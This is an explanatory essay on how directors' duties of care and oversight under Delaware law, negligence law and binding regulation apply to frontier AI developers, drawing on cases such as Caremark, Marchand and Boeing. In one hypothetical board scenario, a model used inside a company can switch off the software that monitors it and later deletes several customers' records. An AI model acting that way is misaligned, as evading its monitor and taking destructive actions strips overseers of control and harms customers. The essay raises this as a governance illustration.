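# Leaders' duties of care compared with binding rules in the governance of AI

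## What a leader's duty is, and what makes a rule binding

Company directors, senior executives and public officials control money, property and powers that belong to other people. Most legal systems therefore place duties on them, broadly to give the work proper attention and not to use it for their own advantage. These duties matter in the governance of artificial intelligence because a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and their leaders decide how long to test a model, who may use it and whether to hold it back.

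A leader's duty is only one way for the law to influence such decisions. Legislators can write particular precautions into a statute and give a regulator the power to enforce them. Courts can order a developer to pay the people it injures. Arguments about AI often confuse these approaches, partly because the phrase "duty of care" appears in more than one of them. This confusion matters in practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier developers' practices as so opaque that safety claims are largely checked by the companies themselves and evaluators they hire. If outsiders cannot check these claims, much depends on what the law requires insiders to do.

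### Care and loyalty

Trust law offers the simplest example. A parent leaves money for a young child and appoints an uncle as trustee. The uncle can invest the money, sell what he buys with it and spend the proceeds. The child cannot instruct him, can hardly judge his work, and bears the loss if he does it badly. Lawyers call this a fiduciary relationship, which Miller, in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013), defines as one in which one party "exercises discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another". That power comes from the beneficiary or, as here, from a benefactor, and is limited to what that person granted. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to use such power for the other person's benefit.

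The core of this duty is loyalty. The Maine Legislature's *§802. Duty of loyalty*, part of the state's version of a model trust code, requires the uncle to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If he sells the trust's house to himself, the child can generally have the sale undone. Miller explains that a disloyal fiduciary must hand over his gains whether or not he did any damage. He also may not act for two parties whose interests conflict, even when he has nothing to gain personally.

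The duty of care concerns competence and attention. The Maine Legislature's *§804. Prudent administration* requires a trustee to act as a prudent person would, using "reasonable care, skill and caution". A trustee who leaves the whole fund in a drawer for ten years fails in this duty even if he takes nothing for himself. Scholars disagree about whether care is properly a fiduciary duty, because many people who are not fiduciaries, such as drivers, must also act carefully.

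A director's relationship to the company is roughly like the uncle's to the child. The leading US developers are mostly Delaware corporations, and according to the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, their directors owe care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Care means making informed decisions. Directors need to read only what is material to the decision, but they must read it critically. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company, which rules out self-dealing and breaking the law for profit. It also requires a good-faith effort to see that managers obey the law, which is part of what lawyers call the duty of oversight, or Caremark duty.

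A fiduciary can serve a purpose instead of a person. *Fiduciary Governance* widens the definition to include power held for "an abstract other-regarding purpose", which fits a charity and arguably a company whose charter commits it to a mission.

### One phrase, two duties

Negligence law has its own duty of care, which everybody owes. A driver, a factory owner or a software company must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, including people who have entrusted nothing to them. Miller quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says that tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, generally leaves people free to look after themselves as long as they do not harm others, whereas a fiduciary must put the beneficiary first.

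A hypothetical frontier developer has a model that hospitals want to use to schedule medication. The safety staff tell the board that they have not tested how the model behaves when patient records contradict each other, and that the test would take two months. The company's lawyers advise that no statute requires the test. A rival is about to launch. The directors, who have no private stake in the outcome, read the papers, question the staff for an afternoon, and vote to release the model. Within weeks, its errors injure patients at several hospitals. The company pays compensation but ends the year far richer than if it had waited, because it won the market.

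The directors have very probably met their duty to the company. They informed themselves, acted honestly, broke no law and made money for the shareholders. Even if the gamble had lost money, they would have a good defence, because under the business judgment rule Delaware courts do not second-guess a loyal and informed decision that turns out badly. The patients, however, can argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test before letting the model influence anyone's medication. The minutes that help the directors against their shareholders may even help the patients prove that the company knew of the risk.

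Directors may also breach their duty of care to their own company even when no outsider is harmed, for example by buying another company after twenty minutes' discussion without looking at its accounts.

The Supreme Court of California drew this distinction in 1986 in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*. According to the complaint, residents of a condominium had repeatedly asked their association's board for better outdoor lighting during a crime wave. One of them, whose home had already been burglarized, put up her own lights. The board ordered her to disconnect them because the association's rules forbade such alterations without its consent. Because of the wiring, she had to switch off all her outside lights to comply, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her.

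The court let her negligence claim against the directors go forward but rejected her claim for breach of fiduciary duty. The directors had met their fiduciary duty to her as a member by enforcing the association's rules. They also had a separate duty not to expose her to an unreasonable risk of injury, and the protective standard for business decisions did not apply to that duty. The court ruled only on whether her allegations, if true, would support a claim, and did not decide whether the directors had been careless.

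It also did not make directors answerable for everything a company does. The company is liable for its own negligence, but a director is personally liable only for authorising, directing or joining in the harmful act, or for unreasonably failing to deal with a hazard that the director controlled and knew of or should have known of. Reasonable reliance on expert advice is a defence. In the hospital example the directors voted for the release, so the dispute would probably be about whether they had reasonably relied on expert advice. Their lawyers had told them about statutes, and the only safety experts in the room had told them that nobody had run the test.

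### Diligence as conduct

Lawyers often call what a careful person does "due diligence", meaning the investigation, testing and monitoring that a reasonable actor does before and while taking a risk. It is a duty of conduct, not of result. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, explained in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state need not succeed in preventing harm, but must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent it as far as possible. This includes assessing risks, paying attention to scientific information and international standards, and taking precautionary measures where needed. The state must both adopt good rules and enforce them vigilantly.

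How much diligence is due depends on the circumstances and the actor's means. The court nevertheless thought that the character of a risk could support a general standard, and it set a stringent one for climate change, which it regarded as an indisputably established risk. There is no comparable consensus about the risks of frontier AI. Kierans and colleagues, who favour the comparison with nuclear power, concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident. Developers therefore have more room to dispute what diligence requires of them.

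In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out six steps for companies that build or use AI. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies and management, look for actual and potential harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, report what it has done, and help put damage right. The steps run side by side and repeat for as long as the risk lasts.

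For a frontier developer, diligence would begin with testing models for dangerous abilities as well as faults, early enough before release that a bad result can still delay the launch. Pre-release testing does not cover models the company already uses internally. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis by Stix and others of how developers may run their most advanced systems in-house for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight. These systems could have wide permissions without outside regulators knowing about them. Diligence would therefore also include monitoring what models do inside the company.

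Security belongs on the list because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate. A developer would also need a plan for incidents. The OECD includes a response plan that a company prepares before deployment, and it provides for suspending a running system temporarily or permanently. Somebody must have the authority to order that suspension or halt a training run, and the procedure is of little use if the person in charge of safety first has to persuade the head of sales.

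A developer may do all of this, have an accident anyway, and still have kept its duty. A developer that skips the tests and has no accident is a bigger problem, because it has been careless but nobody can claim damages for negligence until someone suffers harm.

### Binding standards

A binding standard fills that gap. It is a technical or procedural requirement that a public authority can enforce whether or not anyone has been harmed. If a statute had required the medication test, a regulator with the right powers could have penalised the developer on the day of release. Knowingly breaking the statute for profit would also have breached the directors' duty of loyalty to the company.

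Official guidance is not binding in this sense. The OECD, for example, describes its own principles as voluntary. A developer's safety framework explains how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, but it isn't binding either unless a law or contract makes its promises enforceable. Kierans and colleagues argue, however, that American courts may look to voluntary standards when deciding what reasonable care required. A court can do this only after an injury and a lawsuit. Aviation authorities can audit flight software records before any crash, using a standard called DO-178C that covers documentation throughout the software's life, and a manufacturer that falls short faces legal consequences.

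Requirements also differ in how much they settle in advance. The EU's AI Act contains a very exact one. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra obligations, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetical steps of a computer. An engineer can work that out before training starts. "Reasonable care" is an open standard, which a judge, jury or regulator has to fill in for the case at hand. (The word "standard" is awkward here: a binding standard may be a precise rule or may use open language.)

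An American case from 1932, which Kierans and colleagues retell, shows a benefit and a drawback of open wording. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, and cargo was lost. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because common practice can fall short of reasonable practice. Open wording let the judges require a precaution that no rule-maker had written down, but it also meant that the owners learned exactly what the law expected of them only after the loss.

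An exact number creates a different difficulty, because a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations escapes the presumption however capable it is. The AI Act therefore lets the European Commission designate models of equivalent capability or impact, which is an open test. Exact procedures can also encourage box-ticking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

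Whether a control acts before or after harm is separate from how precise it is. A regulator acts before harm when it licenses, inspects, requires a test or orders a company to stop, while a court awards damages afterward. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that a cap on liability does not limit the accident itself.

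### Five questions

One can compare a shareholder's lawsuit with a regulator's inspection by asking the same five questions of each: who owes the duty, to whom, what conduct it requires, who can enforce it, and what the sanction is.

| | Who owes it? | To whom? | What conduct? | Who can enforce it? | What sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee's duties | The trustee | The beneficiaries | Prudent management, solely for their benefit | The beneficiaries, in court | Reversal of the deal, surrender of gains, repayment of losses |
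| Director's duty of care | Directors and officers | The company and its shareholders | Informed decisions, reasonable attention | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf (a derivative suit) | Damages, unless the charter excludes them (an exculpation clause) |
| Negligence duty of care | Anyone who creates a foreseeable risk | People at risk of injury | Reasonable precautions | The injured person | Compensation |
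| Binding standard | Whoever the law covers | The public, through the state | The test, record or limit in the law | A public authority | A fine, an order to stop or the loss of a licence |
| OECD guidance | Companies that build, supply or use AI | People whom their activities affect | The six steps of diligence | No court; governments promote it through national contact points | None in law |

In the hospital example, the shareholders could enforce the directors' duty by suing on the company's behalf, but they have little reason to because they have just made money. The patients have good reason to sue over their injuries, but the directors did not owe them the duty to make informed business decisions. A regulator could act before either group had a complaint, but only if a legislature had written the requirement and funded the inspectors.

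## The test courts apply to directors

Suppose the medication model ruins its developer instead of enriching it. Hospitals cancel their contracts, compensation payments use up the company's cash, and a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf for releasing the model untested. A Delaware judge would consider other questions first and would probably never decide whether the release was a mistake.

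### Careless decisions

Delaware expects a director to be as careful as a reasonably prudent person in a similar position, but when a shareholder sues, its courts judge the director's conduct by a separate "standard of review", as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. For ordinary decisions this is the business judgment rule, under which the court presumes that the directors acted honestly and on adequate information. A shareholder who complains of carelessness has to show gross negligence, meaning something close to recklessness, in how the directors reached the decision.

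In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent because they had agreed to sell it without informing themselves. They made the decision after a two-hour meeting. They had listened to a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, but had seen no valuation and had not read the agreement. The court held them liable even though the price was far above what the shares were trading at and the deal may well have been a good one.

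Conversely, a careful process protects directors from liability for a bad decision. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, as long as their process was rational or they were trying in good faith to serve the company. The same court later applied this to Block, a payments company. A committee of Block's board had approved paying $306 million for TIDAL, a music service that was losing its major contracts and facing a criminal investigation. The court thought this seemed "by all accounts, a terrible business decision", but dismissed the suit because independent directors aren't liable for terrible decisions they make in good faith.

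### Who pays for carelessness

After *Van Gorkom* alarmed boards and their insurers, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* in 1986. The section lets companies include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Companies adopt these exculpation clauses "almost universally", according to the National Law Review's *An Expansion of 'Caremark'* (2025). A clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain.

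Since 2022 a charter may protect senior officers too, but not against claims that the company brings or that a shareholder brings on its behalf. In such claims, the charter can excuse a chief executive who also sits on the board for a careless vote as a director, but not for careless management as an officer. The clause blocks only damages, so a shareholder can still ask a court to stop a careless decision. However, the shareholder has to hear of it in time, which is unlikely when the decision concerns an unannounced model.

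The company can also pay on a director's behalf. If injured patients sue a director personally and win, section 145 of the Delaware Code lets the company reimburse the damages and legal costs, provided the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a derivative suit, the damages go to the company, so it may reimburse only legal costs, and it needs the court's permission to do so if the court has held the director liable. The company may advance legal costs during the case, and it must reimburse them if the director wins.

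Insurance fills much of the remaining gap, because a company may insure its directors against liabilities that it could not itself reimburse. A policy from an insurer that the company owns must exclude illicit profits, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law, once a final judgment has established them. A settlement usually comes before any such judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims for many companies. The leaders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no such cover and went to trial.

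If the directors in the hospital example had voted after ten minutes without opening the papers, they would probably have breached their duty of care, but they would very probably have paid nothing.

### The duty of oversight

A shareholder who wants damages from directors therefore has to accuse them of something worse than carelessness. In safety cases, this is usually a breach of the duty of oversight, also called the *Caremark* duty after the case of that name.

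Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders said the directors should have been watching. The business judgment rule did not really fit, because it protects decisions and the directors had not decided anything. An older ruling, from 1963, suggested that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage". Allen read that ruling narrowly. He wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that gives the board timely news about legal compliance and business performance. The level of detail in that system is a matter of business judgment.

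Allen then set a very high threshold for liability. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an utter failure to try to set up a reporting system, would show the necessary lack of good faith. Caremark's board had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual, a hotline and lawyers who thought the contracts were lawful. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement under which the company promised some extra supervision and the directors paid nothing.

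Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty its modern form and affirmed the dismissal of a suit against fifteen present and former directors of a bank. Directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it and so miss warnings. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, according to the passage Compliance Week quotes.

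In *Stone*, the Supreme Court also moved oversight from the duty of care, where Allen had placed it, to the duty of loyalty. It made good faith a "subsidiary element" of loyalty, as quoted by Morris James, a Delaware law firm. Because a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, directors who breach the duty of oversight may have to pay damages. But the shareholder has to prove the directors' state of mind. A board that is merely inattentive, even grossly so, has not been disloyal, and the charter excuses its carelessness.

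Directors seldom write down that they are knowingly neglecting their duties, but the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a court can infer it. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had contaminated Blue Bell's ice cream. Meson, a corporate lawyer, counts three deaths, and the company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workforce. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Managers told the directors about "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether that included safety. The court let the claim go forward. According to JD Supra, it reasoned that the duty would be "a chimera" if such discretionary reporting were enough where compliance is "essential and mission critical". Jones Day (2019) quotes the court as saying that the board must at least "make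 a good faith effort—i.e., try".

Jones Day did not consider this a major change, and in a sense it was not, because directors still had wide discretion over how to monitor. But a shareholder could now point to minutes that recorded no board discussion of safety. For a company whose only product can kill people, the absence of any such discussion is evidence of bad faith.

What else counts as mission critical is less certain. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* finds no clear test in the cases. Most of them concern laws central to a company's business, such as those on food or aircraft safety. A 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had compromised, came closer to AI. The court accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for an online provider, but it dismissed the suit and suggested that liability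 without a breach of law would take an "extreme hypothetical". The Center thinks an AI system could create such an extreme case. That is plausible, but no shareholder has yet persuaded a Delaware court of it.

Officers also owe a duty of oversight. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring warnings about sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. In January 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claim. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) explains that an officer's duty depends on context far more than a director's does. In practice, it depends on the officer's job. In September 2025 the court allowed claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer of Teligent, a drug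 company, for failing to tell the board about known regulatory problems. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief because drug regulation was not among his core responsibilities, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

At an AI developer, the heads of safety, security and research would be the obvious counterparts. They see test results first, and a safety chief who conceals a bad result may be more exposed to liability than a director who never receives it.

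### Getting past the first hearing

Everything so far assumes that the case gets going. Most do not, and the reason is partly procedural.

A derivative claim belongs to the company, and the board decides what the company does with its claims. A shareholder must therefore either ask the directors to sue, usually against themselves, or persuade the court that asking would be futile. One way to show futility is to show that at least half of the board could not consider the request impartially because those directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. The shareholder needs specific facts about those directors at the outset, before the stage of the lawsuit when each side must hand over its documents.

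If the charter's exculpation clause excuses carelessness, a careless director faces no liability and so has no conflict of interest. On a board of nine, the shareholder has to present particular facts suggesting that five directors knowingly neglected their duties. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes these as "fairly extreme facts". Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reports that the latest suit against Boeing's directors failed because the shareholders could not present such facts about a majority of the board. Claims against officers also belong to the company, so shareholders face the same obstacle.

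Before suing, a shareholder can look for facts under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which gives a right to inspect company records. This requires little evidence. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court let an Amazon shareholder go ahead because pending competition lawsuits and investigations gave a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing. In another case that year, a judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources.

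In March 2025 the legislature limited the records a shareholder can see mainly to formal ones, such as minutes, papers that went to the board, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Some categories have a three-year limit (Goodwin, 2025). Emails are not on the list, and to get them a shareholder now has to show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. If the company lacks the formal records, the court can order the nearest equivalent. It did so in December 2025, although the company in that case had not appeared in court to argue (A&O Shearman, *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*, 2026).

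The limits on which records shareholders can see could decide a case against an AI developer. Before the amendment, the Delaware Supreme Court had given a shareholder of Palantir, a software company, access to emails because Palantir did its corporate business by email. At an AI company, much of the information about the models' faults is likewise in messages between researchers and their managers. Those messages could show who knew about a failed test and who decided not to tell the board. Under the new rules a shareholder will probably see only the board's slides. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend keeping thorough minutes and resisting requests for emails. The company can also insist that the judge read the documents in full, which makes it harder for a shareholder to quote one alarming line out of context. That is reasonable, but it also gives an advantage to companies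 that manage their records carefully.

The 2025 legislation also protects directors of listed companies in conflict-of-interest cases. If the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, the court presumes that the director has no interest in a deal to which he is not a party, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome that presumption. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new protections as constitutional in February 2026. A shareholder who thinks a listed AI company rushed out a model to please a powerful investor would also face that presumption.

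*2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes the high failure rate of oversight claims to the need to show bad faith and the demand requirement, though it also describes courts as more receptive since *Marchand*. Trials are rare. A suit against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, and according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first such trial involving a public company's director.

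### Three AI boards

A hypothetical frontier developer's board meets monthly to discuss revenue, computing contracts and launch dates. The safety team reports to the head of product, who mentions testing to the directors when he thinks they need to know. No board committee deals with testing. A model then causes a serious accident, and the company loses half its customers.

These directors are at real risk, because their position is very close to that of Blue Bell's board. The shareholder could rely on the minutes, without needing emails, to show that the board never discussed safety. The company could hardly call safety a side issue if it had published a safety framework about catastrophic risks. Its best argument would be that Blue Bell was subject to food-safety law, whereas no statute required these tests. If a customer had misused the model, the directors would also cite a ruling about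 the financial firm B. Riley. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* summarises the ruling as limiting oversight to the company's own compliance and excluding the detection of misconduct by third parties. A shareholder could reply that access controls are the company's own responsibility. A court might well let the case proceed, though that would fall far short of a judgment against anyone.

Another board does receive reports. In January the safety staff report that a model used inside the company can switch off the software that monitors it. They report this again in April and July. Each report is in the directors' pack, but the minutes record no discussion and nobody is assigned to fix the problem. In September the model deletes the records of several large customers.

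The directors could also be liable for consciously ignoring warnings. The three papers show what they received, and the empty minutes suggest that they did nothing. Cadwalader's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability* describes a case about sexual misconduct at eXp, a property company. The court held that failing to respond adequately and in good faith to such complaints may breach the duty. But almost any sincere response helps the defence. In March 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had known about the harassment problem but had taken steps against it. If the AI board had asked for a repair plan in April and accepted a slow one, its members would probably avoid liability.

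The third board, from the hospital example, heard the staff out and released the model anyway. Its members had a reporting system and considered its reports, so the shareholder can challenge only the decision itself. The business judgment rule bars that challenge unless the directors knew the release was illegal. The shareholder might argue that the reports prove the directors knew of the danger. But in the Boeing shareholders' case in August 2026, according to Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), the court did not treat extensive safety reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

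So a board that deliberately took the risk is less likely to be held liable than one that never heard of it. There is some sense in this, because courts want boards to ask about dangers, and a board that hears about one will sometimes act on it. But a company can satisfy the test with a committee, a quarterly report and honest discussion, without taking the precaution. In all three cases, the shareholder can recover only what the company lost.

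Courts give the same deference to directors who act cautiously. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld a board's dismissal of a very successful chief executive in *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*. According to Mondaq (2026), the ruling means that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for harm. If an investor challenged a board for delaying a profitable model by two months to test it, the board could rely on the business judgment rule, as the hospital board could.

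### Raising the standard for AI

Several lawyers think AI changes what directors should have to do. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, takes the most conservative view. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the legal test stays the same, but that the evidence of good faith changes when software filters which problems reach the board. Directors cannot ignore a warning they never received, but they can ignore signs that the warning system has failed, such as an alert rate that stays oddly flat while whistleblowers complain. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, he recommends that a named manager be responsible for each such system and that the board regularly review its performance. Meson adds that the duty begins with the decision to build or deploy AI, and that it concerns process, so directors need not understand how a language model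 works.

Michael Siebecker, another law professor, wants a stricter test. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, he argues that courts are lenient because directors once had no practical way to see deep into a large company, and that they have less excuse now that software can analyse its data. His article *Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* would replace the "gross negligence" test for decisions with "reasonable tech-enabled diligence", and the "utter failure" test for monitoring with "proactive oversight". Directors would sometimes have to show that they had used the available tools, or had considered them and declined for a sound reason. The demands would grow with the company's size. Directors who sought expertise, set up reasonable monitoring and recorded their deliberations would get substantial protection from liability (a safe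 harbour).

In Europe, Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani of Bocconi University propose a "duty of AI due care". Under their proposal, as Board Agenda reported in January 2026, courts would defer only to directors who can show that they questioned and understood the AI tools behind a decision. Directors would not need to write code, but would need to know what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

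These proposals are mainly about boards that use AI to run a company, and would need some adaptation for boards whose companies sell it. Under Siebecker's test, the hospital board would have to explain why it did not use an available safety test. If courts accepted "a rival was about to launch" as a sound reason, the new duty would add little beyond recording that reason in the minutes. Otherwise, judges would have to weigh safety against profit, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent.

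Because of the exculpation clause, a stricter duty of care would, on its own, give shareholders more breaches to complain about but no more damages. For damages to increase, the legislature would have to narrow section 102(b)(7), or the courts would have to treat a failure to use good tools as bad faith. Neither looks likely while other states are competing for Delaware's companies. Skadden notes that those states argue Delaware is already not friendly enough to directors.

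Courts also have serious reasons to defer to directors. Allen thought that judges and juries were ill-equipped to second-guess business decisions afterwards, and that heavy liability would drive able people off boards. Shareholders who want better judgment can elect different directors. He quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had refused to hold a director liable merely for lacking suitable experience, because the company had chosen him. Another reason for deference in the case of AI is that directors owe the duty to the company, so a stricter version could also help a shareholder who sues over a delay.

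Allen's reasons, however, are about investors. An investor with shares in a hundred companies can afford for one of them to take a risk and fail. A patient on the wrong dose cannot spread the risk, and could not vote for the board. This is a good argument for giving the patient or a regulator some power over the decision, but a weaker one for giving shareholders more power.

The United Kingdom already has a stricter standard of care. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience reasonably expected of someone in their role. Directors who know more than that must meet a higher standard. Being ill-suited to the role would not excuse Hand's director under this test. At an AI developer, a retired banker could not plead ignorance of what any competent director of such a company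 should understand, and a former machine-learning researcher on the same board would have to use her expertise.

The Act also voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence towards the company, although the company may buy them insurance. Yet British boards do not face large numbers of claims. Judges there are also reluctant to substitute their commercial judgment for the directors', and a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim. British directors, too, owe this duty to the company, and often a liquidator sues them after the company has collapsed.

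## What shareholder suits over safety have achieved

Boeing's shareholders have twice sued its directors in Delaware over safety. In the first case, the board had hardly any system for hearing about safety, and the suit ended in a large settlement. By the second, the board had the system the settlement required, and the court dismissed the claim. Because the company and the judge were the same both times, the cases show unusually well what the duty of oversight changes in a dangerous business.

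### Boeing before and after the settlement

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a shareholder claim against the directors proceed because, as Debevoise explains, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. Blue Bell's directors were accused of the same failures.

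The parties settled that November. The judge's later opinion in the second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), sets out the terms. Boeing received $237.5 million. It created a safety committee of independent directors and a new safety organisation reporting to it, and required regular safety reports to the board. At least three directors had to know about aviation, engineering or product safety, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* calls this the largest settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware's history.

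Zurn's opinion does not identify who paid the $237.5 million. The families of the dead received none of it and had to be compensated separately. Boeing had already agreed in a criminal case in January 2021 to a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation payments. In 2025 it agreed with prosecutors to pay the families another $444.5 million.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit, flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. Boeing's workers removed the bolts to open the plug and replace the rivets, but did not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had opened or closed a door plug before, and the workers neither recorded removing the bolts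 nor had the job inspected.

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers. They could not argue that the board had heard nothing about safety, because it met at least every two months and discussed safety each time. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and reviewed recent incidents, open risks, repairs to faulty work and a programme for employees to raise concerns. Directors were supposed to hear of significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on legal compliance.

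Directors learned from these reports that the workforce was inexperienced, that Spirit was sending defective parts and that workers were leaving debris inside aircraft. They also learned of poor control over tools, alleged retaliation against employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf, and workers who certified steps they had not completed. The pension funds filled 95 pages of their complaint with such reports and argued that nearly every one was a warning the directors had ignored.

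### Why none of the reports counted as a warning

Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Under the cases she applied, directors must act on a report only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble. It must show this so clearly that a director who ignores it could only be consciously disregarding his duty. The harm that follows must also be similar to what the report warned of.

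Much of the bad news did not support the shareholders' case because it concerned business risk. New staff and late parts make mistakes more likely, but neither is illegal, and Delaware courts let directors decide how much of that kind of risk to take. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance "black and white".

The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 showed directors that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The pension funds said that some of these concerned the records workers must keep when they remove a part, the kind of record that was missing for the door plug. But the reports were too vague for the funds to show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

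The funds' case was strongest on the false certifications, which broke the rules and which the directors heard about repeatedly. According to the 2023 report, the number of cases had stayed steady since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn noted, however, that managers had investigated the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions, and that the reports did not state that the board needed to do anything. She read them as describing a problem that managers were working on.

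The arguments based on the debris, the tools and the alleged retaliation failed because the funds did not claim that any of these had contributed to the blowout. Zurn called what remained "yellow flags".

The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and lawfully. A Delaware court had earlier allowed a similar claim against the leaders of Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted safety law and knowingly put miners at risk to cut costs. Zurn found nothing similar at Boeing. The funds did not claim that the targets themselves were illegal, and according to their own complaint, managers postponed production increases when defects or regulators' orders required it.

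Debevoise concludes that the Boeing ruling does not create stiffer liability for a company that fails again after promising reform, because a second safety failure does not lower the standard for bad faith. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) had described the case as a chance to impose such liability.

### Did the duty fail at Boeing?

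There is a good case that the reforms shareholders won in their first suit against Boeing failed to fix its safety problems. Boeing had the committee, the experts and the reports that shareholders had demanded, and it still delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. The accident investigators described the errors as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues", so they were not an isolated lapse. The reforms also gave the directors their best defence in the second suit.

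The regulator's notices are the most worrying detail. A curious director who read that the FAA had taken formal action against the company would have asked why. Zurn's reasoning left a director who did not ask safer from this claim than one who asked, learned that removal records were going missing, and did nothing. The duty is supposed to encourage directors to seek information, but here it gave them a slight incentive not to seek too much.

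The blowout does not show that the reforms were useless. Nobody has counted the faults the safety committee caught, and it is impossible to know what Boeing would have built without it. The accident also differed from the crashes, which involved software design. The door plug was a manufacturing error, and twelve directors cannot inspect assembly work themselves in a company of more than 150,000 employees.

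Lawyers who advise boards think the ruling shows the duty working properly. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says that Delaware law demands "neither omniscience nor infallibility" from directors, only a good-faith effort. On this view, shareholders and courts check whether directors are making that effort, while a regulator checks whether the aircraft are safe. The FAA, using powers that no shareholder has, grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the blowout and capped Boeing's production later that month.

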